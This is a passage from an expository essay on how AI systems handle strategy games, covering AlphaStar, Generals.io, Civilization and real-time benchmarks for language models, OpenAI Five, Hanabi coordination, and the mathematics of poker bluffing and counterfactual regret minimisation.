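But average speed is a poor guide here, because professionals fill quiet moments with actions that accomplish nothing, such as switching repeatedly between groups of units. Rapid-fire keys further inflated TLO's count. DeepMind clarified five days later that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

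In the replays, MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game, before any fighting, while AlphaStar's came in battle. In each of its five wins over MaNa, AlphaStar had at least one five-second burst at close to 500 actions per minute or more, which is about 40 precise commands. In 15 games between professionals, players mostly made 200 to 350 actions per minute in battle, or about 17 to 29 in five seconds. Some human bursts were faster, but they tended to include routine orders for new units, and no professional clearly exceeded 400 to 450 actions per minute on fighting alone.

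This affects how to judge AlphaStar's spending as well as its fighting. It built large numbers of Stalkers, mobile units that can teleport a short distance, and pulled damaged ones out of danger one at a time. Under ordinary human control, a large army of Stalkers should lose to a large army of Immortals, which are slower and heavier, but under AlphaStar's control it could win. Stalkers were therefore a sound purchase for AlphaStar, but buying them doesn't show that it understood something about the economy that human players had missed.

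Some strong players reject this reading. One former Grandmaster argued that professionals are limited by how quickly they can work out what each unit should do next, since they can press keys much faster than they do in battle. On this view, choosing 40 good commands in five seconds is part of being good at the game, and a program that does it has outplayed its opponent fairly. The objection seems right about the human limit, but it supports a different conclusion from DeepMind's, because thinking quickly in a battle is a different ability from dividing an economy well over ten minutes.

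An opposing objection is that action counts don't measure precision. AlphaStar never clicked on the wrong unit, so it might have kept an advantage even when acting at a human rate. The counts also depend on which actions someone judges to be part of a battle.

MaNa won the exhibition game against a version that used a camera. His win is weak evidence that the full view of the map had been decisive in his earlier losses, because the camera version had trained for only seven days. Agents with about that much training had lost 94% of their games against the agents that beat MaNa, so the camera version might have lost even with the full view.

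The version that played on Battle.net later in 2019 had tighter limits. It used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds. DeepMind notes, however, that the game's counter could record one of these as up to three actions. Its average on that counter ranged from 200 to 259 depending on race, compared with 234 to 317 for its human opponents. TLO, who had helped set the limits, thought its control was excellent but theoretically possible for a human.

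The program had won ten out of ten games against professionals, but under these limits a new version was rated slightly below TLO. Losing the speed and wide view probably explains part of the drop, but it may not explain all of it, because the new version also had to handle three races and several maps.

Vinyals and colleagues varied only the action limit in smaller training runs. Lowering it made the agents much weaker. Raising it also made them weaker, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the faster agents spent their training perfecting small fights instead of exploring strategies. If so, the limit made the matches fairer and also pushed AlphaStar to learn the economic side of the game. The Battle.net results are reasonable evidence that it learned that side about as well as very strong human players, and the 10–0 record adds little to that evidence.

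### One move per half second

Generals.io avoids much of this dispute. Each player makes at most one move per half-second turn, so nobody can win a battle by issuing 40 commands while the opponent issues 20. The program still has some advantages, since it chooses a move in about 32 milliseconds on a laptop and considers the whole visible board each time, while a person has to read the board and decide within the half second. A slower version of the game would test strategy better, but the comparison is already much fairer than in StarCraft.

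The program's history shows that self-play can easily produce a player that invests its resources poorly. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes a first version that imitated human games and then improved by playing itself. It always ended up gathering its army and attacking, and it never took castles. This style got it into the top 100 on the public ranking, but it lost to people who defended soundly and slowly built up a lead.

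The remedy at that stage was to reward the program for getting ahead as well as for winning. Each position *s* received a score

φ(*s*) = *c*₁ log(land ratio) + *c*₂ log(army ratio) + *c*₃ log(castle ratio)

where each ratio compares the program's holdings with the opponent's. A move from *s* to *s*′ then earned an extra φ(*s*′) − φ(*s*). Over a whole game these extras add up to the final score minus the starting score, since everything in between cancels. With the final score set to zero, the total is the same however the game goes, so the extras don't change which strategy is best. They only give the program earlier hints about its progress.

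The hints changed the program's style considerably. Depending on the values of *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, Straka got a player that expanded more aggressively, one that hoarded its army or one that went for castles. All of them easily beat the version without hints. Adding a small pool of past opponents brought the program into the top 25, though it won only about 10% of its games against the best humans.

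The 2026 agent was trained without the human games, the hints or the pool of opponents. A simulator that ran thousands of times faster let it learn from wins and losses alone. A player that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general on a full-sized map, so training began with the generals two to six cells apart, and the distance increased as the agent improved.

Training took seven days on four graphics chips, or 672 chip-hours. AlphaStar's league used about 400,000 chip-hours, but its chips were older and its game was much more complicated. According to Straka and colleagues, the hints would still have helped at first. In a smaller experiment, they gave an advantage of 150 Elo points after a day of training, but only about 90 after two days.

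The agent then played on the public ranking for two months, from April to June 2026. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won about 70% of its games against people rated 100 or more, the top of the human range.

The agent's record against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, was 189–67, and 256 games leave little doubt about who is stronger. Its record against shimatetsu was 32–18, but Straka and colleagues put the lower limit for its true win rate at 51%, so it may be only slightly better than that player. Both players knew they were facing a program and met it through ordinary matchmaking. By the time Straka wrote up the project, the agent had slipped to second on the ladder, as others were building on its published code.

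These results show that the agent's mix of growing, defending and attacking works against the strongest human players available, but they don't show how much its economy and its tactics each contribute. The agent had also beaten Human.exe, the best of the older hand-written bots, 13–0 in rated games. That bot's maker singled out how the agent moves its army in complex situations.

### Keeping track of a hidden base

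Sending an army is only worthwhile if the player has some idea where the enemy is. Straka and colleagues looked for signs that the network estimates the enemy's location. The network divides the board into blocks of 3 by 3 cells, and its attention heads determine how much weight each block gets. They found that one of these heads followed the enemy general.

In one game the researchers describe, the head at first spread its attention over a wide band of the map, at roughly the distance the rules allow between generals. After the first contact with the enemy, on turn 44, its attention narrowed to about a third of the map. By turn 55 it was concentrated more strongly on one area, although the agent had seen nothing new. The researchers suggest that the lack of an attack was informative, because an enemy based nearby could have attacked by then.

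The researchers then compared the head's favourite block with the true position in 2,048 games.

| Stage of the game | On the right block | Within one block |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After meeting the enemy, general still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| After seeing the general | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

The middle row matters most because it covers cases where the agent hasn't seen the general, yet this head still points to the right neighbourhood about four times in five. That is good evidence that the network holds something like a belief model. It is weaker evidence about how the agent decides, since the researchers did not establish that its moves depend on this head. A more direct test would be to change the head's output and see whether the army goes to the wrong place.

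The network is given information that human players have to remember, which helps it make this kind of inference. Its input includes the opponent's land and army totals for the last 512 turns, taken from the same scoreboard that human players watch, and records of where enemy units were last visible.

### Language models in Civilization

Language models have to allocate resources without having practised the game millions of times. The Civilization series is a demanding test of this, and reaction speed doesn't matter because players take turns. Each player runs a civilisation over thousands of years, founding cities and dividing their output among science, trade, culture, religion and war. Players can win in several ways, so they also have to watch which one each rival is pursuing.

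In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) connected models from four families to Civilization VI and analysed 23 games. They describe this as a pilot that is too small to rank the models. A game lasts more than 300 turns, and the model has 76 tools for observing the game and acting in it. It receives only the information it requests.

The models were instructed to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to victory, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats that a check could have revealed in advance, the model didn't check at all in the last 20 turns.

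*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes one of these failures. The model had built the leading trade network and was close to a diplomatic victory, but over about a hundred turns French culture had spread through every city on the map. The model detected this too late to stop it peacefully, and on turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons. France still won, by a different route from the one the model was trying to block. In another game, the model built a strong scientific economy while France spread its religion for 76 turns.

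Wilkinson partly blames the interface. A human player sees notifications and movement on the map without asking for them, while a model receives only the information it requests. This explains why a missed check does so much harm, but not why the models checked less often than they had been told to. Checking uses very few resources in this game, so a trade-off between scouting and growth does not explain the missed checks.

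The models also had trouble carrying out their own plans. Andrews and colleagues had them write down what they intended to do next, and found that they carried out between 48% and 66% of these plans within the next ten turns, depending on the model. The models may have had good reason to abandon some of the others, such as a plan to build a market when an army appears at the border. But a player that drops a third to a half of its near-term plans will struggle to make investments that pay off only once they are finished.

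Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a separate benchmark, also called *CivBench*, that uses Civilization V. They argue that a single win or loss after hundreds of turns is too little evidence of how a model played. They trained predictors to estimate each player's chance of winning from the state of the game at each turn, then used them to follow seven language models through 307 games. A good economy therefore still counts toward a model's score, even if the model squanders it late in the game.

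### Language models in real-time games

Language models are at a disadvantage in real-time strategy games because they can take many seconds to answer. *RTSGAMEBENCH* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) removes this disadvantage by pausing the game while the model generates its answer. The benchmark uses Beyond All Reason, an open-source game with larger maps and armies than StarCraft II. The model receives a description of the game state and images of the map, and in full games it makes decisions once per minute of game time. The game's own software handles details such as routes and targets.

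The opponents were the game's built-in bots at three levels of difficulty. Each model played 30 games per level, and human players played 10 using the same interface. The researchers also set a production task in which the player must reach targets for economy and output before time runs out. The table gives win rates from the easiest level to the hardest.

| Player | One-on-one games | Production task |
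|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 60% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 100%, 43%, 30% | 93%, 67%, 20% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 67%, 13%, 10% | 93%, 77%, 7% |
| Grok-4.6 | 73%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 83%, 23% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 57%, 7%, 0% | 73%, 20%, 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 20%, 0%, 0% | 47%, 7%, 0% |

Grok-4.6 did slightly better than Gemini-3.7-Flash on the production task but couldn't win a single one-on-one game above the easiest level. In more detailed measurements at that level, Grok gathered and spent at least as large a share of the resources as Gemini and kept an army of at least equal total value, but its units were less advanced and it destroyed fewer enemies. Kim and colleagues suspect that winning depends on building better units and committing them to battle, as well as running a productive economy.

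The harness made as much difference as the model. Gemini-3.7-Flash won every one-on-one game at the easiest level with the harness that Kim and colleagues designed, but only 17%, 43% and 80% of games with three harnesses adapted from earlier work. The new harness lets the model give orders to whole groups of units. It also lets the model specify in advance what units should do if circumstances change, which the model evidently needs because it gives orders only once a minute. At the middle level, its win rate fell from 43% to 7% without the group orders and to 20% without the memory of earlier events.

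Humans still play much better than the models, and because of the pause, faster reactions can't explain the gap. The gap was wider when a player had allies or several enemies. No model won more than 20% of games in which it was on the smaller team or faced three rivals, even at the easiest level, while humans won at least 70% at every level. Some of these results come from smaller, cheaper models, so they may understate what the largest models can do.

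*LLM Skirmish* (2026) handles the speed problem differently, by having each model write a program before the match. The program then plays a real-time strategy game on its own. Both sides start with one fighting unit, three economic units and a building that makes more units, and a side wins by destroying the other's building. The model must decide in advance how its program will divide resources, including what to do about attacks that may never come.

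In February 2026, five models played 100 matches each. Claude Opus 4.5 won 85, GPT 5.2 won 68, Grok 4.1 Fast won 39, GLM 4.7 won 32 and Gemini 3 Pro won 26. Newer models have since overtaken all five. In the first round, Claude invested too heavily in its economy, which left it open to attack by GPT 5.2. Gemini's short programs instead made fighters that required few resources and attacked immediately, and it had the best record in that round.

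The models could read the results of each round before writing a new program for the next, and four of them improved. Between the first and fifth rounds, Claude's average win rate against all the programs in the benchmark rose by 20 percentage points, GLM's by 16, GPT's by 7 and Grok's by 6. Gemini's fell from 70% in the first round to an average of 15% in the later ones. It had loaded more of the old match records into its context than the others, and the organisers think the extra text degraded its performance. GPT had a different problem with one fifth-round program, which contained 39 helper functions and ranked in the bottom tenth of all programs.

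The four improvements may reflect learning from experience, but the models might also have written better programs on a second attempt without seeing any results. A comparison group that rewrote its programs blind would settle the question. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the learning explanation. It found little evidence that models that repeatedly played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers learned from their earlier games. However, an *LLM Skirmish* player can keep a lesson as a line of code, which remains in the next match even if the model doesn't remember why it wrote it.

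## Coordinating as a team: Dota 2, Hanabi and human partners

Coordination means choosing actions that fit those of partners with the same goal. Two drivers who meet in a narrow tunnel both want to get through, and it hardly matters which one backs up, as long as only one does. Neither gains by deceiving the other, but each still has to guess what the other will do.

How hard it is to coordinate depends on the partner. Copies of one program that train together, like those on OpenAI Five's winning Dota 2 team, can settle on matching habits over millions of games. Programs that train separately may develop habits that work well in training but fail when the programs play together. People rarely get to train with a program, and they bring their own habits. A program that coordinates perfectly with its copies may therefore coordinate badly with other programs or with people.

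### Five copies of one network

Each copy of OpenAI Five's network controlled one hero and had its own memory of the game. The copies received nearly the same information, because teammates in Dota 2 share their view of the map. An extra input indicated which hero each copy controlled.

In 2018, OpenAI wrote that the system had no explicit communication channel between the heroes' networks. This surprised Irpan (2018), who wrote in a blog post that he had expected the heroes to need at least some communication, such as a report of what each teammate had just done. They could probably manage without it because each copy had trained only alongside others that behaved the same way. If all five receive the same information about a fight and would evaluate it the same way, they have little need to communicate.

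Before each decision, the final version pooled a quarter of the copies' processed observations, so a hero could respond to details that only a teammate's copy had received. Berner and colleagues did not test whether these details mattered. The copies' memories stayed separate, so no copy had direct access to another's plans.

The developers encouraged teamwork mainly through the rewards. Heroes earned points for their own results, such as collecting gold, and training blended each hero's points with the team average. If ρ_i is hero *i*'s own reward and ρ̄ is the average over all five heroes, hero *i* received

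*r_i* = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

where τ is a number from 0 to 1 that OpenAI called "team spirit". At 0, each hero learns only from its own reward. At 1, all five receive the average.

Suppose a badly wounded hero stays in a fight and dies, which allows a teammate to kill an enemy. The hero who dies loses 1 point. The teammate gains, say, 400 gold at 0.006 points each and 300 experience at 0.002 each, for a total of 3 points. The kill itself subtracts a fixed 0.6, because the gold and experience are already worth a lot, which leaves 2.4. If the other three heroes gain nothing, the average across all five is (2.4 − 1)/5 = 0.28.

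| Team spirit τ | Hero that dies | Hero that gets the kill | Each other hero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.62 | 1.76 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The dying hero breaks even when (1 − τ) = 0.28τ, or τ ≈ 0.78. Below that level, the hero's net reward for the sacrifice is negative, even though the team gains. The example omits some terms, including the wounded hero's remaining health and an adjustment for the enemy team's rewards.

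OpenAI Five's team spirit, τ, started at 0.3 and finished at 1. *Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018) describes an earlier version in which it went from 0.2 to 0.97. It started low because a hero that shares everyone's rewards is rewarded for events it had no part in, which makes it hard to learn what its own actions achieve. In short test runs, heroes with no team spirit learned fastest at the very start, but runs at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them.

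Complete selflessness seems unnecessary. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent, whose team spirit only reached 0.8, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. In another small experiment, they removed all intermediate rewards and left only winning and losing. That agent learned much more slowly and played the early game worse, but it still appeared to coordinate its fights later on.

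### The match against OG

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OG was no longer the strongest team by then, and Irpan (2019) noted that one ranking had it 11th. But OpenAI Five had also won all ten of its games against three other professional teams since October 2018, so the result was probably not a fluke.

The match left out much of normal Dota 2. The rules limited both sides to 17 heroes and barred items that let a player control several units at once. Berner and colleagues say they excluded these items to avoid added technical complexity. According to The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019), the developers said at the event that the items would have given the program an unfair advantage. Both reasons may have played a part.

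Hand-written rules also determined which abilities OpenAI Five's heroes improved, which items they bought and which of those they kept in reserve, and controlled the courier that delivers items. A separate program chose the heroes from a pool of only 17. That pool allows about 4.9 million match-ups, few enough to compute the network's predicted chance of winning each one. The match therefore tested coordination during play much better than it tested preparation.

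The network took 217 milliseconds on average to react to an event, and the June 2018 version took 80. A typical person takes about 250 milliseconds to respond to something they see, though Berner and colleagues think people are probably slower than that during an actual game. The difference is modest for a single hero but may matter more for a team, because five copies of the network can respond to the same event at once, while five people may have to tell each other what they are doing.

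Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka of OG said in LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI* that he thought OpenAI's program was very good at bringing its heroes together and outnumbering its opponents, and that it kept track of how long each hero needed to arrive. The constant pressure made it hard for OG's players to communicate.

JerAx said that against a stronger human team, OG would have avoided such fights and split up to attack undefended parts of the map. He thought OG had instead been too confident of winning the fights. His teammate Johan "N0tail" Sundstein similarly told The Register that "we just had to split them up", referring to the program's heroes (*OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros*, 2019). In a forum discussion started by gwern, one commenter argued that the 17 permitted heroes did not include the highly mobile ones that make splitting up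 work. If so, the restrictions favoured the kind of coordination that OpenAI Five did best.

OpenAI Five also spread its gold more evenly than OG. Human teams usually concentrate gold on a few "core" heroes and leave less for the "support" heroes. At the end of the first game, the gap between the richest and poorest hero was just over 7,000 gold for OpenAI Five and over 18,000 for OG, according to The Game Haus. OpenAI Five's gap was smaller partly because it won more fights, and everyone involved in a winning fight earns gold. But its supports also took kills that a human player might have left for a core.

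JerAx called the human practice of saving gold for a core a strong habit that isn't always right. If every hero has good items, he said, "you can't just nullify one guy" to stop the team. Sharing gold more evenly may be a real discovery about Dota 2, but the reward formula could also explain it. With team spirit at 1, a piece of gold brings the same reward whichever hero collects it, so there is no direct incentive to save it for a core. Any preference for cores has to come from their greater usefulness later in the game. OpenAI Five did learn some of this preference. Berner and colleagues report that it came to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes as training went on.

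### People as teammates

After the match, OpenAI had people play alongside the program. The presenter Sheever and the commentator Blitz, with three copies of the network, played against the commentators Capitalist and ODPixel, who also had three. OpenAI (2019) had assumed that this would need special training and was surprised by how well it worked without any. Later that month, 18,689 people tried the cooperative mode in the program's public trial, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

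Testers said they felt supported by their teammates. Sheever recalled that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point", and said the hero acted as if she knew what she was doing when she didn't. One would expect the same behavior from a network that treats every teammate as a copy of itself. A partner who adapts to people would have noticed her mistake, or at least allowed for it.

The exhibition could not show how much skill the teams lost by including people, because both sides had the same mix. A fairer test would compare a team of two people and three copies of the AI with a team of five copies, and with a team of five people as skilled as those two. Dota 2 also makes some coordination easy, because a player who sees three heroes attacking a tower can join in.

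MIT Technology Review's *A team of AI algorithms just crushed humans* (2018) described OpenAI Five's networks as learning to cooperate with their AI teammates. The match against OG supports that description. Much more evidence would be needed to show that they had learned teamwork in general, because their teammates in training were always copies of themselves. Human teams also rely on familiarity. JerAx said that OG's Anathan "ana" Pham has such a personal style that most people on another team would find it hard to match.

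### Hanabi and private conventions

The card game Hanabi makes the problem of unfamiliar partners much harder to avoid. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to build a stack in each of five colours, from 1 up to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token to give a hint. A hint identifies every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

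Programs trained by self-play can score very well with copies of themselves, but *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) concludes that self-play does not solve the problem of coordinating with people. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already noted that a strategy with a high self-play score is of little use if teammates have to follow it exactly. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, a 2021 paper from Johns Hopkins, reports that different self-play programs do not work well together either.

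The reason is that hints can convey more than their literal meaning. Suppose that, early in training, a program happens to give red hints when its partner's newest card is playable. Its copy learns to play that card after a red hint, they score more points, and the habit becomes fixed. A blue hint would have worked just as well, and another training run may settle on blue. Programs from the two runs then play very well with their own copies but misinterpret each other's hints when they play together.

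*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game small enough to calculate the loss in points. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees whether a cat or a dog is present, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

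Copies can agree through training that "on" means cat, and they will score 10 every time. With a stranger, let *q* be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he always guesses, signalling earns on average

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

and removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5. Signalling is better only if *q* is above 0.75. Without an agreed meaning, *q* is about one half, so the signal earns nothing on average and Alice should remove the wall.

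### Training for strangers

Other-Play, a training method from 2020, discourages conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. It swaps interchangeable labels, such as the colours in Hanabi, differently for each partner. A red hint may then reach the partner as a blue one, so a private meaning for "red" stops earning points. In Cat & Dog, swapping labels would make the light useless and leave the wall as the best choice. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reports that Other-Play programs scored higher with people than self-play programs did.

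Off-Belief Learning controls how a program interprets its partner's past moves. At level 1, it treats those moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it learns almost nothing from a hint beyond its literal content. At level 2, it interprets them as the moves of a level 1 player, and each higher level likewise assumes a partner one level below. Each level can infer more from a hint than the last, but the meanings build on a common starting point rather than on conventions that arose by chance in training.

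Fukushima and colleagues measured how much hints convey beyond their literal content. For each card played, they calculated the chance of failure from the literal hints and visible cards alone. If eight unseen cards fit the hints and three of them are playable, the chance of failure is 5/8. They then subtracted the actual failure rate from the average predicted rate and called the result the convention gap. The gap is positive when players fail less often than predicted from the hints' literal content and the visible cards.

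| Players | Convention gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Pairs of people | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | +16.4 |
| Pairs of simple rule-based programs | −0.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | +1.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 5 | +21.7 |

In the games between people, 5.3% of the cards played failed. On the same turns, the card that looked safest from the literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time. The players evidently inferred more from their partners' choices than the literal information. They came from an online community that publishes its conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. A gap can also arise without any convention, because a partner tends to point to playable cards.

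In the games with AI partners, people failed more often when the partner did not reason about intent. They were randomly paired with one of three programs, two of which chose hints by reasoning about intent, while the third, Outer, did not. The cards people played had a similar literal risk with all three, between 38% and 41%, but the plays failed 34.4% of the time with Outer and only 14.4% with the best of the others. Two participants made more than half of the plays, but the contrast with Outer also held when comparing each participant's own games with different partners. Perhaps people kept reading intentions into Outer's hints that weren't there.

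A good score does not guarantee that people like their AI partner. Fukushima and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, in which people preferred rule-based Hanabi partners to ones trained by reinforcement learning, although they scored similarly with both. One possible reason is that people find fixed rules easier to predict. In another study that Fukushima and colleagues cite, 41% of participants thought a partner that used implied meanings was human, compared with 24% for a partner that did not.

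### Language models as partners

Hayler and colleagues used nine simple cooperative games to test whether language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about human conventions, can coordinate with strangers. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine, even though they were playing with copies of themselves and had instructions to choose strategies that would work with an independent partner.

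In Cat & Dog, pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points that removing the wall guarantees. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that neither meaning of the light was inherently better, then used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, assumed that "on" meant dog, which it called the natural convention, and guessed wrong. Several other models turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it.

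Some much smaller models, including Qwen3-14B, almost always removed the wall. Newer models do not show a consistent improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often.

Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%, and turned the light on every time regardless of the animal. It behaved as if it and its copy shared a convention for using the light, but they had none. Gemini 3 Pro used the light consistently enough to coordinate with its copy. OpenAI Five's copies had learned their habits by playing together, whereas two copies of a language model start with the same general training and may never have had to agree on what the light should mean.

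When all the models were given the same written principles of coordination, they consistently chose the safe 5 points in Cat & Dog and cooperated better in a range of the other games. The researchers also generated such principles automatically, and these could work better than ones written by hand. However, the benefit depends on independent developers adopting the same principles before their models play together, as Hanabi players do when they learn a published system.

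*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides stand-ins for human partners, which are programs trained partly to imitate the players in more than 100,000 human Hanabi games. It uses them to test a range of AI partners, including the language model DeepSeek-R1. Researchers can run many more games with stand-ins than volunteers would play. They can also test whether a model's hints make sense to someone with human habits, though not whether a person would want to play with the model again.

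## Acting on hidden information: poker, Stratego and Fog of War chess

Hanabi players want their partners to infer as much as possible from their moves, but poker players face opponents who read their moves just as closely and use what they learn against them. Acting on hidden information therefore means estimating what the other side has while controlling how much one's own moves reveal.

Programs can't play poker the way they play Go, mainly because poker requires secrecy. As Zhang and Sandholm point out, a player's best action in one situation can depend on what the same player would do in a different one. Suppose a player bets with a worthless hand. The bet wins the pot if the opponent folds and loses money if the opponent calls. A sensible opponent will consider how often this player bets with nothing, so the value of the bet depends on what the player would have done with the other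 hands they might have held.

Poker opponents can adjust to a predictable player. They will fold to someone who bets only with strong hands and call someone who bets with every hand. A good player therefore has to bet with strong hands and some weak ones, and in a simple case a little algebra gives the right proportion.

### How often to bluff

Two poker players have reached the last round of betting, with *P* chips in the pot. The first player's hand is either certain to win or certain to lose, and only that player knows which. The first player can bet *B* chips or check, which means betting nothing. After a bet, the second player can call by matching it or fold and give up the pot.

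Let *b* be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins *P* + *B* against a bluff and loses *B* against a strong hand, so on average it earns

*b*(*P* + *B*) − (1 − *b*)*B* = *b*(*P* + 2*B*) − *B*

Folding earns 0. If calling earned more than that, the second player would always call and the bluffs would lose money. If it earned less, the second player would always fold and the strong hands would win nothing beyond the pot. The bettor does best when calling and folding earn the same, which happens when

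*b* = *B* / (*P* + 2*B*)

Now let *c* be the share of bets that the second player calls. A bluff wins *P* if the second player folds and loses *B* otherwise, so it earns

(1 − *c*)*P* − *cB* = *P* − *c*(*P* + *B*)

Checking a losing hand earns 0. The second player takes the profit out of bluffing by calling just often enough to make a bluff earn 0 as well:

*c* = *P* / (*P* + *B*)

With a pot of 100 and a bet of 100, one third of the first player's bets should be bluffs, and the second player should call half of the bets. If the bet is larger, a greater share of bets should be bluffs, and the second player should call less often.

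| Bet into a pot of 100 | Share of bets that are bluffs | Share of bets to call |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 67% |
| 100 | 33% | 50% |
| 200 | 40% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 9% |

To see what bluffing is worth, suppose strong and weak hands are equally common and the bet is again 100. A player who never bluffs averages 50 chips, because a good opponent folds to every bet and the player wins only the pot with strong hands. A player who bets every hand also averages 50, because the opponent always calls, so the player wins 200 half the time and loses 100 the other half. A player who bets every strong hand and half the weak ones averages 75, whatever the opponent does. At equilibrium the bluffs themselves average nothing, and the extra profit comes from the strong hands, because the opponent now has to call some of the time.

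Both formulas contain only the sizes of the pot and the bet, and nothing about the opponent's thoughts, so a program could bluff perfectly in this example by drawing a random number. Its opponent would still fold better hands to worthless ones. A well-judged bluff is therefore poor evidence that a program understands what other players believe, even if a human would have reached the same decision by thinking about those beliefs.

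To take advantage of a particular opponent's mistakes, the program needs more information, but only a count of how often that opponent folds. Against someone who calls only 30% of these bets, each bluff earns 70 − 30 = 40 chips on average, so the program should bluff with every weak hand.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

In a larger game nobody can solve the equations by hand. Many poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program plays both sides over and over and keeps a running total for each action. The total is called regret. It measures how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action than by playing as they did:

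*R_T*(*a*) = Σ_t [*v_t*(*a*) − *v̄_t*]

Here *v_t*(*a*) is what action *a* would have earned in round *t*, and *v̄_t* is what the player's actual mixture of actions earned. In the next round, the program chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probability proportional to their regret. If no action has positive regret, it gives every action the same probability.

The betting example illustrates the method. The pot and the bet are both 100, and the bettor always bets with a strong hand. Each round covers one strong hand and one weak one. If the bettor bluffs with the weak hand with probability *x* and the opponent calls with probability *y*, bluffing is worth 100 − 200*y* and calling is worth 200*x* − 100. Suppose the program starts by bluffing every time and calling half the time.

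| Round | Chance of bluffing when weak | Chance of calling | Value of bluffing | Value of calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0 | +100 |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | −100 | −100 |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 0 | −100 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | +100 | −100 |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | +100 | −100 |
| 7 | 50% | 0% | +100 | 0 |
| 8 | 100% | 0% | +100 | +100 |

In round 1, always calling would have earned 100, but calling half the time earned 50. Calling therefore has a regret of +50 and folding has a regret of −50, so the program always calls in round 2. That makes bluffing unprofitable, so the opponent stops bluffing. The program then stops calling, and bluffing becomes profitable again.

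The strategies in individual rounds cycle, but their average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium, in which the bettor bluffs with half the weak hands and the opponent calls half the bets. Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Getting ten times closer to the equilibrium may take a hundred times as many rounds.

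A full game has many decision points, so CFR keeps separate regrets for each information set, a group of positions that look the same to the player about to move. It weights each outcome by how likely chance and the opponent are to bring the game there. The weighting is "counterfactual" because it leaves out the player's own probability of going there. If that probability were included, a situation the player currently avoids would have no weight, and the program would never learn how to handle it.

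The method produces bluffs from totals of chips won and lost, without representing what the opponent believes. Its weakness is that it needs a lot of memory, because it has to store numbers for every information set. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compressed versions have handled games with up to 10^14 information sets, while no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^164 states.

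### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's poker programs, Libratus and Pluribus, dealt with the size of hold'em in two stages. Before a match, each program ran a form of CFR on a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only certain bet sizes. This gave it a rough strategy for the whole game. During play, it searched from the current situation to work out a more detailed strategy.

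That search covered every hand either player might hold, because bets based only on the program's own two cards would have revealed those cards. Two-player hold'em has about 1.6 million possible pairs of hands (1,326 × 1,225), which fit easily in a computer's memory.

In January 2017, Libratus played four professionals who specialised in two-player hold'em. They played 120,000 hands over 20 days, and the professionals shared $200,000 according to their results. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each set of cards twice, giving the human at one table the cards that the program had at the other. Libratus won an average of 14.7 chips per hand, or 0.147 of the 100-chip big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand), and about 1.76 million chips in all. All four professionals lost, and a margin that large over so many hands is very unlikely to be due to chance.

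Pluribus played six-player poker in 2019. Because several opponents might each have many possible hands, its search depended on shortcuts specific to poker. It also looked only a few moves ahead. Unlike in Go, a single number can be a misleading estimate of the position where the search stops, because the position's value depends on how everyone plays afterwards. Pluribus therefore assumed that each player could choose among several ways of continuing from there.

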